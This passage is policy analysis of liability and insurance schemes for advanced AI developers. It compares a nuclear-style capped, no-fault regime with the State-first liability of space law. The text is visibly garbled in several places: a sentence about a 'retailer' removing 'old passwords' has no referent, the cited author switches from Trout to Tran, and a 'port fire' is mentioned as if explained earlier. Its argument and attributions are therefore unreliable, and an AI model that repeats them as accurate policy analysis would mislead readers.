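In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. These companies alone would be liable to third parties, regardless of fault and up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to buy insurance, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets. Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they would have reason to check a model's safety and charge more for a risky one.

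The nuclear model differs from space law mainly in who pays first. Under the Liability Convention, the State pays first and may later recover money from the company, whereas under the nuclear model the company and its insurer pay first. This gives the company a more direct reason to take care, which is the best answer to the worry that a State's guarantee makes companies careless.

The nuclear model's weakness is its limit on liability. Suppose an AI agent causes $900 million of damage abroad and the developer's liability is capped at $500 million. Unless the State covers the rest, victims receive about 56 cents for each dollar they lost. Under the space rules, they could claim the full $900 million from a State.

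Exclusive liability also fits AI less well than it fits nuclear power. A plant's operator runs the reactor every day, but an AI developer may know little about what its customers do with a model. If the retailer were not liable to outsiders, it would have less reason to remove old passwords. Trout's proposal avoids most of this problem by covering only catastrophes and near-catastrophes, where the model's own abilities are likely to matter most. Shutting down one hospital's servers would probably not qualify, but the same mistake across a whole country's hospitals might, even if doctors kept every patient safe.

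Limiting the system to advanced developers also makes it easier to run. There are only a few such companies, but far too many businesses use their models for a regulator to insure and inspect each one. The main gap is again a model that anyone can download, since its developer cannot control how people use it and may be in a country that has not joined the system.

Tran is more doubtful about the State's part in such a scheme. Governments back nuclear power and vaccination partly because the public benefits from them, and it is less obvious why taxpayers should guarantee a company's chatbot. But a catastrophe might cost more than either the company or its insurers could pay. If the State will end up paying anyway, as it did for most of the port fire under the lower British limits, it could at least charge developers for the guarantee in advance. The fee could be higher for companies that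 give their models more freedom to act without approval.
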